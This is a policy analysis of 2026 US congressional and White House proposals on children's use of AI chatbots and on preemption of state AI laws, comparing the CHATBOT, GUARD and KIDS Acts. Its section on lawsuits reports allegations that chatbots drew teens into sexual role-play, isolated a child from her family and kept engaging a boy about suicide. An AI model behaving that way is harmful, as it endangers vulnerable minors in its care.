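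**Limited preemption.** No section of the draft overrides state AI laws as a whole. Its only general section on preemption preserves any "generally applicable law", including one that may address AI. The draft therefore falls well short of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", the aim stated in its title, and of creating "one rulebook for AI", as Blackburn (2026) argued it would in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*.

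Some titles of the draft have their own preemption clauses, as Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* pointed out. The clause mentioned earlier that preserves state rules giving minors greater protection is in KOSA. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* warned clients not to assume they could retire their state compliance programmes. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* that she did not expect the bill to affect state rules on AI bias and automated decisions.

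This made the draft a poor trade for anyone who mainly wanted preemption. AI companies would take on a new duty of care, new lawsuits and compulsory age checks, and would still have to follow most state laws. Cruz seems unlikely to accept that. Blackburn's office gave him a copy before the release, but his position was unclear, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*.

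The draft was also badly suited to a six-week timetable. Several committees could claim jurisdiction over parts of it, and Roll Call noted that most of the bills in it had not had a markup in the current Congress. It did have varied supporters. Blackburn listed the recording and film industries, a mother whose son died after online bullying, AI safety groups and the conservative activist Mike Davis. Such broad support is useful in a negotiation, but each of them supported the draft because of a different part and might withdraw if that part were removed.

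### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared two days later. It has seven parts, beginning with children and ending with preemption. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* noted that the administration wanted Congress to turn the framework into law by the end of the year.

On children, it recommends that Congress:

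- give parents tools to manage privacy settings, screen time, content and accounts
- require "age assurance" from AI services that minors are likely to use
- require those services to have features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm
- confirm that existing children's privacy protections apply to AI, including limits on using children's data to train models

These recommendations are milder than they may sound. The framework's example of age assurance is "parental attestation", in which a parent vouches for the child's age. That would be cheap and would spare families from uploading documents, but a 12-year-old with access to his mother's email could probably fake her attestation. The privacy recommendation covers only "existing" protections, which end at age 13, and the framework does not mention COPPA 2.0.

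The White House framework does not mention KOSA, a duty of care or a ban on companion chatbots. In it, the White House tells Congress to avoid "open-ended liability, that could give rise to excessive litigation". This reads like a rejection of the first title of Blackburn's draft, since a duty to take reasonable care against any foreseeable harm is a very open-ended form of liability. The National Law Review's *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) found that the two documents also differed on Section 230 and copyright. Blackburn would declare that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. The administration believes such training is legal and wants to leave the question to the courts.

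In April, Blackburn nevertheless wrote that her bill would accomplish "the six key objectives" of the White House framework. The framework has seven parts, and the one she left out may well be preemption.

#### Which state laws the White House would override

The framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It then lists three things that states should not be able to do:

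- regulate AI development
- "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without AI
- penalize AI developers when someone else uses their models to break the law

The third resembles Section 230. If a fraudster used a chatbot to write thousands of scam emails, a state could prosecute the fraudster but could not fine the chatbot's developer. Congress would be giving AI developers new protection from the states while Blackburn was trying to remove the protection websites already have under Section 230.

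States would keep their power over zoning, including for data centres, and over their own use of AI in policing or schools. They would also keep "laws of general applicability", which apply to everyone, not just AI companies.

The framework is less clear about state child safety laws than it first appears. Trump's December order said the recommendation should not propose overriding otherwise lawful child safety laws. But the framework's section on children protects only "generally applicable laws protecting children", and gives bans on child sexual abuse material as the example. The section on preemption protects laws of general applicability, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers".

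Steptoe read this as leaving child safety laws alone. That is possible if "particular laws" means laws written specifically for AI. But the phrase begins with "including", so the particular laws are most naturally examples of general ones. On the second reading, the White House had narrowed its promise in three months, and a state law on children's use of chatbots would no longer be protected. Congress would have to choose between the two readings when it wrote the legislation.

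### How the proposals compare

| | KIDS Act, March substitute | Blackburn's draft | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty of care** | None for platforms, which need policies on four kinds of harm instead; none for chatbots | Chatbot developers owe one to all users; online platforms owe one to minors | None recommended |
| **Age checks** | Pornography sites only | Chatbots, but not social media | AI services that minors are likely to use; a parent's word could be enough |
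| **Parental controls** | Social media, messaging and games, but not chatbots | Social media, games and other KOSA platforms; minors cannot use companion chatbots at all | Recommended for privacy, screen time, content and accounts |
| **Liability** | Keeps state tort and product liability law | Lets people sue AI developers over defective products; repeals Section 230 after two years | Warns against open-ended liability; no state penalties for developers over other people's crimes |
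| **State laws** | A ceiling for games and some other subjects; overrides chatbot laws that "conflict" | No general override; states can exceed KOSA | Overrides "unduly" burdensome AI laws; keeps general laws, zoning and states' own use of AI |

The House and White House texts are closer to each other than either is to Blackburn's. Both rely more on tools for parents and specific features than on a general duty on companies. A package that combined them would have suited Cruz's aims fairly well, but 60 votes would have been hard to get in a Senate that had voted 91 to 3 for a duty of care.

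### An example: California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 shows what these preemption clauses would mean in practice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must:

1. tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled
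2. have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
3. remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
4. take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
5. warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
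6. report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027

People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is more.

**Under the KIDS Act,** most of this would probably survive. The federal chatbot rules protect only minors, so they don't conflict with California's notice to adults. The reminder rules are compatible because both laws use three hours. California's rule on sexual content is broader than the federal one, since it covers what a chatbot tells a minor to do as well as the images it shows, but a company can easily obey both. The federal title doesn't address warnings about suitability or reports to a state office.

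California's suicide protocol is less certain to survive. Congress would have required companies to provide a hotline number when a minor raises suicide, while California requires them to prevent harmful content. If "conflicts" means only that a company can't obey both laws, the protocol stands. If it also covers state laws that upset a balance Congress struck, a company could argue that Congress considered the problem and chose the hotline. That argument seems weak, but a court might accept it.

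SB 243's right to sue for $1,000 is probably the provision most exposed to preemption. The bill preserves tort law and general consumer protection law, but this right isn't clearly either, because it is new and enforces rules written for one kind of product. Even if it were preempted, a bereaved family could still sue for ordinary negligence, though that is usually harder to prove than a company's failure to give a required reminder.

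**Under Blackburn's draft,** California could keep all of SB 243, but parts of it would apply much less often. Neither the chatbot duty nor the companion ban has its own section on state laws, and SB 243 doesn't prevent companies from obeying either of them. SB 243's rules for adults would not change, but its three-hour reminder for minors applies only when minors use companion chatbots, which the draft would forbid.

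California's reminder requirement would still apply in two situations. First, some minors would get past the age checks, although the operator would have to remind them only if it knew they were minors. Second, California's definition covers chatbots based on what they can do, while the federal ban covers them based on what they are designed to do. A general-purpose assistant that a 15-year-old treats as a friend might therefore count as a companion in California without falling under the federal ban.

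Under the White House framework, which rules California could keep depends on the ambiguous phrase about "particular laws to protect children". If Congress followed Steptoe's reading, the state could keep its rules for minors. It would have more trouble defending the notice to adults and the annual reports, since neither is specifically a child safety rule.

On the narrower reading, SB 243 gets no special protection because it applies only to AI companies. Each duty would survive only if it did not amount to an undue burden or to regulation of AI development. The notice that the chatbot is not a person would probably survive because it imposes almost no burden. The suicide protocol is more vulnerable because a company may have to change how it trains its model to prevent a chatbot from producing certain content, and California would then arguably be regulating development. Congress would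 presumably replace the protocol with a federal rule on self-harm, as the framework recommends, but the framework doesn't specify how strong that rule should be.

The draft that promised one rulebook would therefore do the least damage to California's law, while the White House's proposal could do the most, even though the White House had said it would spare state child safety laws.

### Court verdicts, Texas and the case for separate bills

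In March, juries also found against Meta and YouTube, which Congress had failed for years to regulate. A New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta, which the state attorney general had accused of failing to protect children on its apps. A Los Angeles jury found against both companies in a case about whether the design of their products had harmed a young user. Blackburn wrote in April that, after these "landmark" verdicts, there was "more momentum than ever before" to hold technology companies accountable.

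The verdicts helped supporters of a duty of care because technology companies could no longer say that nobody had proved to a jury a link between their designs and harm to children. But they also gave opponents of new legislation an argument, because both cases relied on existing state law. New Mexico won $375 million without KOSA, so a senator might reasonably ask how much KOSA would add. The best answer is that lawsuits come after the harm, take years and produce different results in different states, while a federal duty would apply to every platform from the start.

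The verdicts made a uniform federal standard more attractive to the companies, but only if it protected them from cases like New Mexico's. None of the three texts clearly did. The KIDS Act expressly keeps state tort and consumer protection law, the White House framework dealt with AI laws and would leave general laws in place, and Blackburn wanted to make suing easier.

The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 that month, which showed that at least one children's bill could pass there without an AI bill attached. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 9 Bills, Full Committee* (2026) lists a House version of COPPA 2.0 on the agenda for 5 March, but the committee approved only the other eight bills that day.

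Cruz was also under pressure from Texas legislators, who wrote to him in March and again in April. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January, forbids people to develop AI systems intended to encourage suicide or produce child sexual abuse material. The White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development. Read literally, its proposal would block part of a law passed by Texas Republicans, as well as the California laws that Cruz more often complained about.

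The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology, wanted a national AI standard but argued that Congress should keep it separate from children's legislation. There is a reasonable practical case for this, since rules on testing advanced models or auditing hiring software have almost nothing to do with children, and most of KOSA has nothing to do with AI. If Congress joins the two, a dispute about autoplay can hold up a rule on model testing. A combined bill can also keep growing, as Blackburn's draft did when it expanded from children and AI to include electricity bills and copyright.

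Those who wanted to combine the subjects had two replies. Blackburn argued that they were no longer separate because AI had made the existing dangers worse. She said people were using it to generate child sexual abuse material, and chatbots were drawing children into sexual role-play and encouraging users to kill themselves. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the more political argument, quoted earlier, that preemption could not pass without other measures attached to it.

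Blackburn's point is a strong argument for legislating on chatbots, where the two subjects overlap, but it isn't a reason for a chatbot bill to also decide whether Colorado may regulate hiring software. Only Kratsios gives a reason for that, and it is about votes. His argument also depends on senators who care about children accepting preemption in exchange for a bill, when they could try to pass the popular half by itself.

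## What Cruz introduced and promised in April and May 2026

On 28 April, Cruz introduced a bill on children's use of AI chatbots, joined by Republican John Curtis of Utah and Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California. The bill met his six-week forecast only if he made the forecast on or after 17 March.

It was only one bill, though, and there is no sign that Cruz produced a combined package by 12 May, the last day that could count as within six weeks. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 4 May, lists the chatbot bill on its own. On 12 May Cruz was still promising a committee vote on four children's bills and had not said whether he would combine them.

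The chatbot bill also did not advance the AI half of the package, which House members were working on separately. On 27 April, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which would turn many recommendations of a 2024 House task force into law. Obernolte's office expected him to introduce another AI bill within weeks, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

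### The CHATBOT Act as introduced

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) covers public websites, online services and apps whose "primary function" is to provide an AI chatbot. It exempts chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as customer service or technical help, and products that mainly teach. The definition covers ChatGPT and companion apps like Character.AI. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot inside a social media app, because the app's main function is something else. This is a large gap because teenagers can confide in either kind of chatbot.

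The bill calls users under 13 children and users from 13 to 17 teens. If a company knows that someone is a child, it may let that child use its chatbot only through a family account, which a parent controls. The parent can:

- limit the child's time on the chatbot
- switch off badges and other rewards for frequent use
- switch off notifications
- block purchases
- stop the chatbot from sending messages the child didn't ask for
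- make it display a label stating that it is AI, and choose how often
- limit how long it can remember what the child has told it
- read a full record of the child's conversations, with tools for analysing them
- receive an alert if the child tries to get around a setting

Each control defaults to its most protective setting. The sponsors say the bill limits manipulative design features (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*), but it doesn't ban any of them. For example, a parent can turn back on badges that reward a nine-year-old for talking to a chatbot every day.

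Teens do not need a family account, but the company must notify a parent and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before a teen it knows to be under 18 creates an account. That phrase comes from the 1998 children's privacy law, under which a parent might give consent by signing a form or using a credit card. If the parent later withdraws consent, the company must disable the account.

If a parent consents but doesn't set up a family account, the company must fix the settings for time, rewards, notifications, purchases, unprompted messages and labels at their strictest. The meaning of "strictest" is obvious for most of these, but not for time. The strictest time limit would be zero, and the sponsors can't have meant to lock out teenagers whose parents had just consented. Companies would presumably offer several limits and apply the lowest. The bill doesn't specify what that should be, so it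 could be 20 minutes a day at one company and five hours at another.

Companies could not use a minor's personal data to target advertising, but they could show an advertisement that responds to the minor's latest message. If a 12-year-old asked which running shoes to buy, the chatbot could show her a shoe advertisement in reply, but it could not use that conversation to target another one at her the next day.

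The rules would take effect a year after the bill became law. Companies would then have to close any existing account belonging to a known child without a family account, or to a known teen without parental consent, and delete its data. Families would have 90 days to ask for a copy.

All of this depends on the company knowing the user's age. The bill uses the broader of the two tests described earlier, the one in the Senate's KOSA, so a company also counts as knowing a user's age if a reasonable person would have known it from the circumstances. But the company does not have to verify ages or collect age information that it wasn't already collecting.

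The FTC would enforce the whole bill. State attorneys general could sue over the rules on family accounts and consent, but not over the advertising ban. Families could not sue under the bill. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) incorrectly states that individuals could claim up to $5,000 per violation. The error probably comes from confusion with a House bill, also called the CHATBOT Act, which covers chatbots that pose as licensed professionals and does let individuals sue.

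Given Cruz's record, the clause on state laws is surprisingly mild. It overrides state laws only where they conflict with the bill, and it lets states provide "greater protection to children". But the bill defines a child as someone under 13, so a state with stricter rules for 15-year-olds could not rely on that provision if a chatbot company challenged the rules in court. The sponsors may have meant "children" in its everyday sense, in which case changing the word to "minors" would solve the problem.

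The supporters were a varied group. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* lists the American Federation of Teachers, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention and Encode AI, among others. Committee staff told Axios that AI companies had seen the text and that they expected to change it. (The committee did amend the bill before approving it in August.)

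### The GUARD Act

Cruz also sits on the Senate Judiciary Committee. On 30 April, two days after he introduced his own bill, that committee approved Hawley's GUARD Act 22 to 0, and Cruz voted for it. Adam Raine's parents, Matt and Maria, and Megan Garcia watched the vote, according to the National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026).

Cruz's bill leaves the decision to parents, but Hawley's would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions, even with a parent's permission. One expert told Education Week (2025) that this was "very different from what we've done for pretty much every other technology". Hawley's bill had 19 cosponsors, compared with three for Cruz's. One of them was Mike Lee, who had voted against KOSA in 2024.

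The committee approved a narrower text than the one Hawley introduced in October 2025. The original, which Blackburn's draft had followed, would have required all AI chatbot users to create accounts and prove their ages. The substitute, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions. Medill News Service's (2026) report on the vote still described the original rule.

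The substitute also redefined an AI companion. The original definition covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship or emotional interaction. The new one is mostly about how a chatbot behaves. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and it must do so in one of these ways:

- it persistently responds with affection or attachment, or engages with the user's emotional disclosures
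- it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity"

A general-purpose assistant might meet this test. Suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT about his parents' divorce every night and it answers warmly. A court could well call that an emotional interaction involving emotional disclosures. OpenAI would then have to check the age of every ChatGPT user or make its answers less sympathetic.

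Cruz said after the vote that the bill still needed revisions. He objected to the ban, which he described as applying to all chatbots, and praised the Alpha School in Texas for its "extraordinary results using AI with kids". The approved text does not ban minors from all chatbots, and a program that only explains fractions would stay legal for children. But Cruz had found a real problem, because the bill's definition of a companion might well cover a tutor that appears as a cartoon character, remembers that a child had a bad week and tries to cheer her up.

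According to Mollenkamp in *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom*, Maddie Daly of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that the definition would also cover an airline's customer service chatbot that imitates sympathy. This seems less likely, because the bill exempts chatbots that give only contextualized replies and can't discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. An airline could easily limit its chatbot to flights and luggage.

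Other parts of the GUARD Act apply to all AI chatbots. Each would have to disclose at the start of every conversation that it is not human, and remind users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The bill would also create two federal crimes. A company could face a fine of up to $250,000 per offence if it knew, or recklessly ignored, that its chatbot was doing either of these things:

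- engaging minors in sexually explicit conduct, or describing such conduct to them erotically
- soliciting, inducing or coercing minors to kill or injure themselves, or to commit violence

Because the first crime covers descriptions, it would apply to the typed sexual role-play that the House's KIDS Act leaves out.

The US attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the rules on age checks, notices and companions. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation but could not seek damages. The bill would leave in place any state law that is at least as protective. So neither Cruz's bill nor Hawley's would give AI companies the single set of national rules that most of them wanted.

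### A 12-year-old and a 15-year-old under each bill

In a hypothetical family, a 12-year-old girl and her 15-year-old brother each want to use a general AI assistant for homework and a companion app that offers a character to befriend.

**Under the CHATBOT Act,** if the girl gives the assistant her real date of birth, it must turn her away until one of her parents sets up a family account. Once she is in, she gets no notifications or badges and can't buy anything, and her parents can read whatever she writes. The same rules apply to the companion app, so she can have a chatbot friend if a parent allows it.

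Her brother needs a parent's permission to open an account on either app. If his mother only consents, he gets the strictest settings, and the bill gives her no right to read his conversations. If she sets up a family account, she can relax the settings and read everything. He might want the family account for the longer time limit but dread his mother reading his conversations, which is why she wants the account.

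The consent rule applies only when a teen creates an account or profile, so if the assistant works without one, he can also use it without asking anybody. His sister can't do this if the company knows her age, because the rule for children covers any access.

Now suppose the girl enters a birth year that makes her 21. She uses the chatbot as an adult would until the company acts on signs that she is younger. If she spends the next month asking for help with sixth-grade fractions and complaining about her teacher, the FTC could argue that the company should have realized she was a child.

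Under the GUARD Act, both children can use the homework assistant without giving an age or involving a parent, provided it doesn't count as a companion. Their parents gain no controls. The children see the notices about AI and professional advice, and the criminal provisions discourage the company from letting the chatbot turn sexual or push them towards suicide.

The companion app must keep out both children. To open an account, a user has to prove that he or she is an adult, and typing in a date of birth is not enough. If the children already had accounts when the law took effect, the company would have to freeze those accounts until someone passed an age check. Their father could not give them permission, but he could pass the check himself and hand them his phone. The company would have to recheck his age periodically, and he would presumably pass each time.

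Congress could pass both bills without much difficulty. The children would then have no companion app, and the girl would need a family account to use the assistant.

### The lawsuits and the evidence of harm

The case for both bills relied heavily on parents who had sued chatbot companies after a child's suicide. Nhando described four of these lawsuits:

- **Garcia.** Sewell, the 14-year-old son of Megan Garcia, spent his last months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, according to his mother. In January 2026 she agreed to settle with Character Technologies, the company behind the app, and with Google.
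- **Montoya.** Juliana Peralta, who was 13, died in November 2023, less than three months after opening a Character.AI account. The complaint alleges that a chatbot called "Hero" used role-play and affirmation to isolate her from her family.
- **Raine.** Adam Raine was 16. His family alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content, some with more than 90 percent confidence, and never ended a session or alerted his parents.
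- **Lacey.** The family of Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, alleges that ChatGPT held long conversations with him about suicide and reinforced his thoughts of it.

These are allegations. A settlement doesn't establish what happened, and Nhando reported no verdict in any of the four cases, unlike in the March cases against Meta and YouTube.

In the Raine case, OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family alleges that he could easily get past those messages. Both accounts could be accurate. If they are, ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and kept giving a response that wasn't working. A jury would still have to decide whether OpenAI should have done more and whether that would have saved him.

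Nhando found that neither Senate bill would have required OpenAI to act on any of the 377 messages. The hotline rule in the House's KIDS Act would apply, but it is close to what OpenAI says ChatGPT already did. The GUARD Act's suicide offence would apply only if the chatbot had solicited, induced or coerced the boy, and the company had known or been reckless. Cruz's bill would have let the boy's parents read the conversations if they had chosen a family account.

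The Raines also allege that, before releasing the version their son used, OpenAI removed a feature that automatically ended such sessions. Neither Senate bill would forbid a company to remove such a feature, because neither contains a duty of care. Blackburn's draft might, since a court could find that a company exercising reasonable care would have kept it. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, also thought Congress should focus on platform design, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

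Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported that OpenAI introduced new safety features for teenagers after a family alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". A company that makes such changes without a law requiring them can later reverse them.

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often chatbots harm children, because families sue over the worst cases. Court records also leave out children who benefit, such as a child who practises a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then has it with a real friend. Cruz's bill would direct the National Science Foundation to study how minors use chatbots for companionship and how this affects their mental health and their relationships with other people. The study would also cover chatbots that flatter or agree with young users too readily.

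The study's schedule is plainly mistaken, because the foundation would have two years to carry out or commission the study but would have to report its findings after one. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, would separately report on how many parents had opened family accounts, whether the controls worked, and how long a conversation can run before a chatbot starts to depart from its intended behaviour. That drift is one reason to let parents limit a chatbot's memory. The auditors' report would not be due until two years after the rules took effect.

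That may still be the right order if some of the allegations are true and the rules do little harm. This reasoning is stronger for switching off badges than for banning a whole category of product, because a mistaken ban would also take companions away from any children they help.

Politicians had another reason to act before the November elections. A Politico poll in April found that 43 percent of adults thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 33 percent thought the opposite, according to Mollenkamp. The poll was about AI in general, so it is weak evidence of what adults think about chatbots and children.

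### The dispute over age checks

The children in these lawsuits allegedly got access by giving false ages. Nhando argued that Cruz's bill would miss many of the children who most needed it, because its protections begin only when a company knows a user is a minor.

The bill's knowledge test is a partial answer. A chatbot company sees far more of what its users think and do than most businesses see of their customers, so it would take a risk by ignoring signs of a user's age. But the FTC would have to notice the problem and bring a case, which could take years. Some companies might check everyone's age to be safe. The bill permits this, though it limits what they can do with the data.

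Hawley's bill requires age checks. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill that age verification "becomes a form of identity verification" because it typically involves a government ID or biometrics. Someone with an embarrassing medical question might therefore not ask it. The committee's substitute partly meets this objection, because most chatbots would no longer need to check ages. However, a woman who tells a chatbot that her diagnosis frightens her is making an emotional disclosure, so the chatbot may count as a companion and still have to check her age.

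Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the GUARD Act but raised concerns about privacy and security. Privacy advocates fear that stored identity documents would attract hackers. The bill requires companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it in transit, delete it when they no longer need it and never sell it. Companies can also rely on a bank, app store or phone operating system that has already established the user's age from identification. Someone still has to hold the document, but this is much safer than having every companion app store users' driving licences.

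The free speech objection may be harder to answer. Mollenkamp reports in *Family accounts would be mandated for kids in chatbots bill* that NetChoice, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, has persuaded courts to block many state age-verification laws, at least temporarily. Hawley's supporters can cite a 2025 Supreme Court decision that upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. But that case dealt with sexual material that states may keep from minors, and most of what a companion chatbot writes is legal for a 15-year-old to read.

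Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, believed the government had a strong chance of winning. He argued that chatbot companies have a more "diluted" speech interest than social media companies. This is plausible, because a chatbot's reply is not obviously anyone's opinion. But the First Amendment also protects people who want to read something, so the companies could argue on behalf of their users as well as themselves.

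Cruz's staff wanted a bill that courts would not strike down, which probably explains why it has no age checks. Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, still objected to "ID gates" and demands for documents that prove a parent's relationship to a child. The text largely contradicts her, since it doesn't require companies to verify ages or to demand a government ID from teens or their parents. Her objection to state supervision of lawful speech is stronger, because a 17-year-old would need a parent's permission to open an account. A court could block the consent rule on that ground, even if it left the default settings in place.

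Neither approach will stop a determined teenager. Age checks would probably keep out more 12-year-olds than a box asking for a date of birth, but much of the burden would fall on adults. That burden is easier to justify for an app that sells romantic role-play than for a general assistant, so whether it is justified depends largely on how narrowly Congress defines a companion.

### Parents' access to conversations

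In September 2025 Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that she had thought her son was using "something like a video game". Family accounts are a direct response to cases like hers, in which a parent who could read the conversations might have seen what was happening.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, argued that the parental controls on messaging in the House package could harm children in "unsupportive or even abusive households". Cruz's bill would go further by giving parents the full text of what their children wrote.

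For example, a 12-year-old might ask a chatbot whether it is normal for her father to hit her. If her father manages the family account, he can read the question, and the bill makes no exception for such a case. A 15-year-old who wonders if he is gay faces a similar problem if his parents would throw him out for it. He has some protection if they consent to an ordinary account, but they can insist on a family account instead.

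The sponsors reply that most parents want to help but currently can't see what is going on. Cruz said chatbots had left many parents "in the dark". The 1998 privacy law already gives parents considerable control over the data websites collect from children under 13, so for younger children the bill extends an existing principle. Parents can also refuse to let a young child use a chatbot, with or without a new law. A child in danger at home could still talk to a teacher or call a helpline.

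This is a good defence of parental control, but it doesn't show that parents need a full transcript. Under the bill, a mother could receive an alert when her son tried to get around his time limit, but the company wouldn't have to alert her when he wrote that he wanted to die. She would have to find that message herself among months of homework questions, perhaps with the help of the analysis tools.

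An alert about suicide risk, without the transcript, would have given parents like Garcia much of what they needed and exposed less of what other children want to keep private. Some alerts would still go to an abusive parent, so the bill would need an exception for suspected abuse, which companies would sometimes misapply. Even so, this seems a better compromise than giving every parent full access to the transcripts.

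### The promise of 12 May

By mid-April, Cruz had privately "made a commitment to move KOSA forward soon", according to Blackburn in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump’s Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026). He made the commitment public on 12 May, when he appeared unexpectedly at a rally held by bereaved parents near the Capitol.

Cruz told them, "We are going to pass it out of the Commerce Committee," and then through the Senate (Rozen, 2026, *US social media legislation gains momentum as key Republican senator pledges support*). He also promised to work with House leaders to "get it signed into law this year", according to SAVE (2026), a suicide prevention charity that co-hosted the rally. This promise was more ambitious than the one in March and much easier to check.

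KOSA had 76 cosponsors by then, well over the 60 votes needed to end debate, but Cruz's committee had held it for almost exactly a year without a vote. His spokesperson told Rozen that his support was "consistent" with his earlier statements but gave no details of what he would do next.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Cruz said the markup would cover KOSA, COPPA 2.0, the Kids Off Social Media Act and the CHATBOT Act. Lawmakers were discussing a new version of COPPA 2.0 that could pass both the House and the Senate. The committee had approved the Kids Off Social Media Act early in Cruz's chairmanship.

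The first three dealt mainly with social media and children's data, so the chatbot bill was the AI part of the list. None of the four was a general AI law, and nobody reported that Cruz had promised the parents anything about state AI laws.

Blumenthal, a KOSA sponsor who spoke at the same rally, was worried about the length of the list. "We don't need more bills. We need KOSA," he said. Andrew Zack of the nonprofit Family Online Safety Institute had a similar concern, telling Mollenkamp that COPPA 2.0 was more likely to pass because it was narrow, and that combining bills could bring in free speech problems. Cruz could have met both objections by holding separate votes on the four bills at one meeting.

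Cruz gave the parents no date, and a committee spokesperson said the committee had not set one. Later that week, Mollenkamp reported that Cruz planned to hold the markup within the next month, or by mid-June.

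## The attempt to trade state AI laws for children's safety rules, June and July 2026

By June, Blackburn and the White House had taken over the effort to combine AI and children's safety legislation. On 8 June, Axios' *Scoop: White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* reported that they were negotiating a trade. The White House would back the Senate version of KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with digital imitations of real people. In return, Congress would override some state AI laws.

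This was roughly the package Cruz had forecast in March, but it was four weeks past the latest deadline his forecast allowed, and he was no longer leading it. In *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that relations between Cruz and Blackburn had been frosty since she abandoned his moratorium in 2025. He thought the White House might be able to reconcile them.

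### What each side stood to gain

The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, which it had failed to achieve twice in 2025. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative group, attended one of the White House's meetings on the package. He said officials understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption" and were looking for something that could get 60 votes, according to the Politico report *White House's new push to block state AI* (2026).

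Blackburn wanted to pass KOSA and was also running for governor of Tennessee, with the primary on 6 August. Zweifel-Keegan noted that a legislative victory would help her campaign, as would an endorsement from Trump, who had refused to choose between the two members of Congress in the race. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, pointed out the irony that, as governor, Blackburn might want to sign the kinds of state laws she was now offering to override.

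Technology companies wanted relief from state laws, and the White House reportedly met Apple, Meta, Google and xAI separately from the children's groups. Meta also had reason to like the package because it could shift some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. Blackburn was expected to include the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages and obtain parents' consent before minors download apps.

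In mid-June Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA, according to *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* on The Nexus of Privacy, an activist's blog. An advocate who had worked on the bill said in Mitchell (2026), *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, that if Meta could accept KOSA, "that makes me very concerned that it's a KOSA that I wouldn't want." But a company might accept a duty of care it dislikes if the same package removes dozens of state laws and gives its competitors the job of checking ages, so Meta's change of position doesn't show that anyone had weakened the bill.

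### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act has less to do with children. The version introduced in 2025 would give everyone, famous or not, the right to decide whether others may use a realistic computer-generated copy of their voice or appearance. If someone released a song using such a copy of a country singer's voice, the singer could sue whoever made it. A platform hosting the song would have to take it down after she complained, or it could be liable too.

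That version had exceptions for news, documentaries, criticism and parody, and the right could pass to a person's heirs for up to 70 years after death. It also preserved state digital replica laws that existed at the start of 2025, so Tennessee's ELVIS Act would have survived. The sponsors reintroduced a revised version of the bill in May 2026, according to AlgeriaTech.

The bill brought musicians and actors into the coalition and covered the "creators" in Blackburn's promise to protect "kids, creators, and communities". It also gave people who did not object to KOSA a new reason to oppose the package, because platforms afraid of being sued over fakes may also remove legitimate parodies.

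### Which state laws Congress would override

Blackburn's spokesperson told Axios that the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". Her office described it as preemption by subject matter, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. Under this approach, Congress would override state laws only on the subjects the federal bills covered.

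How much state law this would override depends on how broadly Congress defines a subject. Suppose a state requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a 15-year-old opens an account. KOSA has no such requirement. If Congress overrides only state laws that conflict with KOSA, the state can keep its rule, because a company can obey both. If Congress instead overrides all state laws on "children's safety on social media", the state loses its rule and no federal consent rule replaces it.

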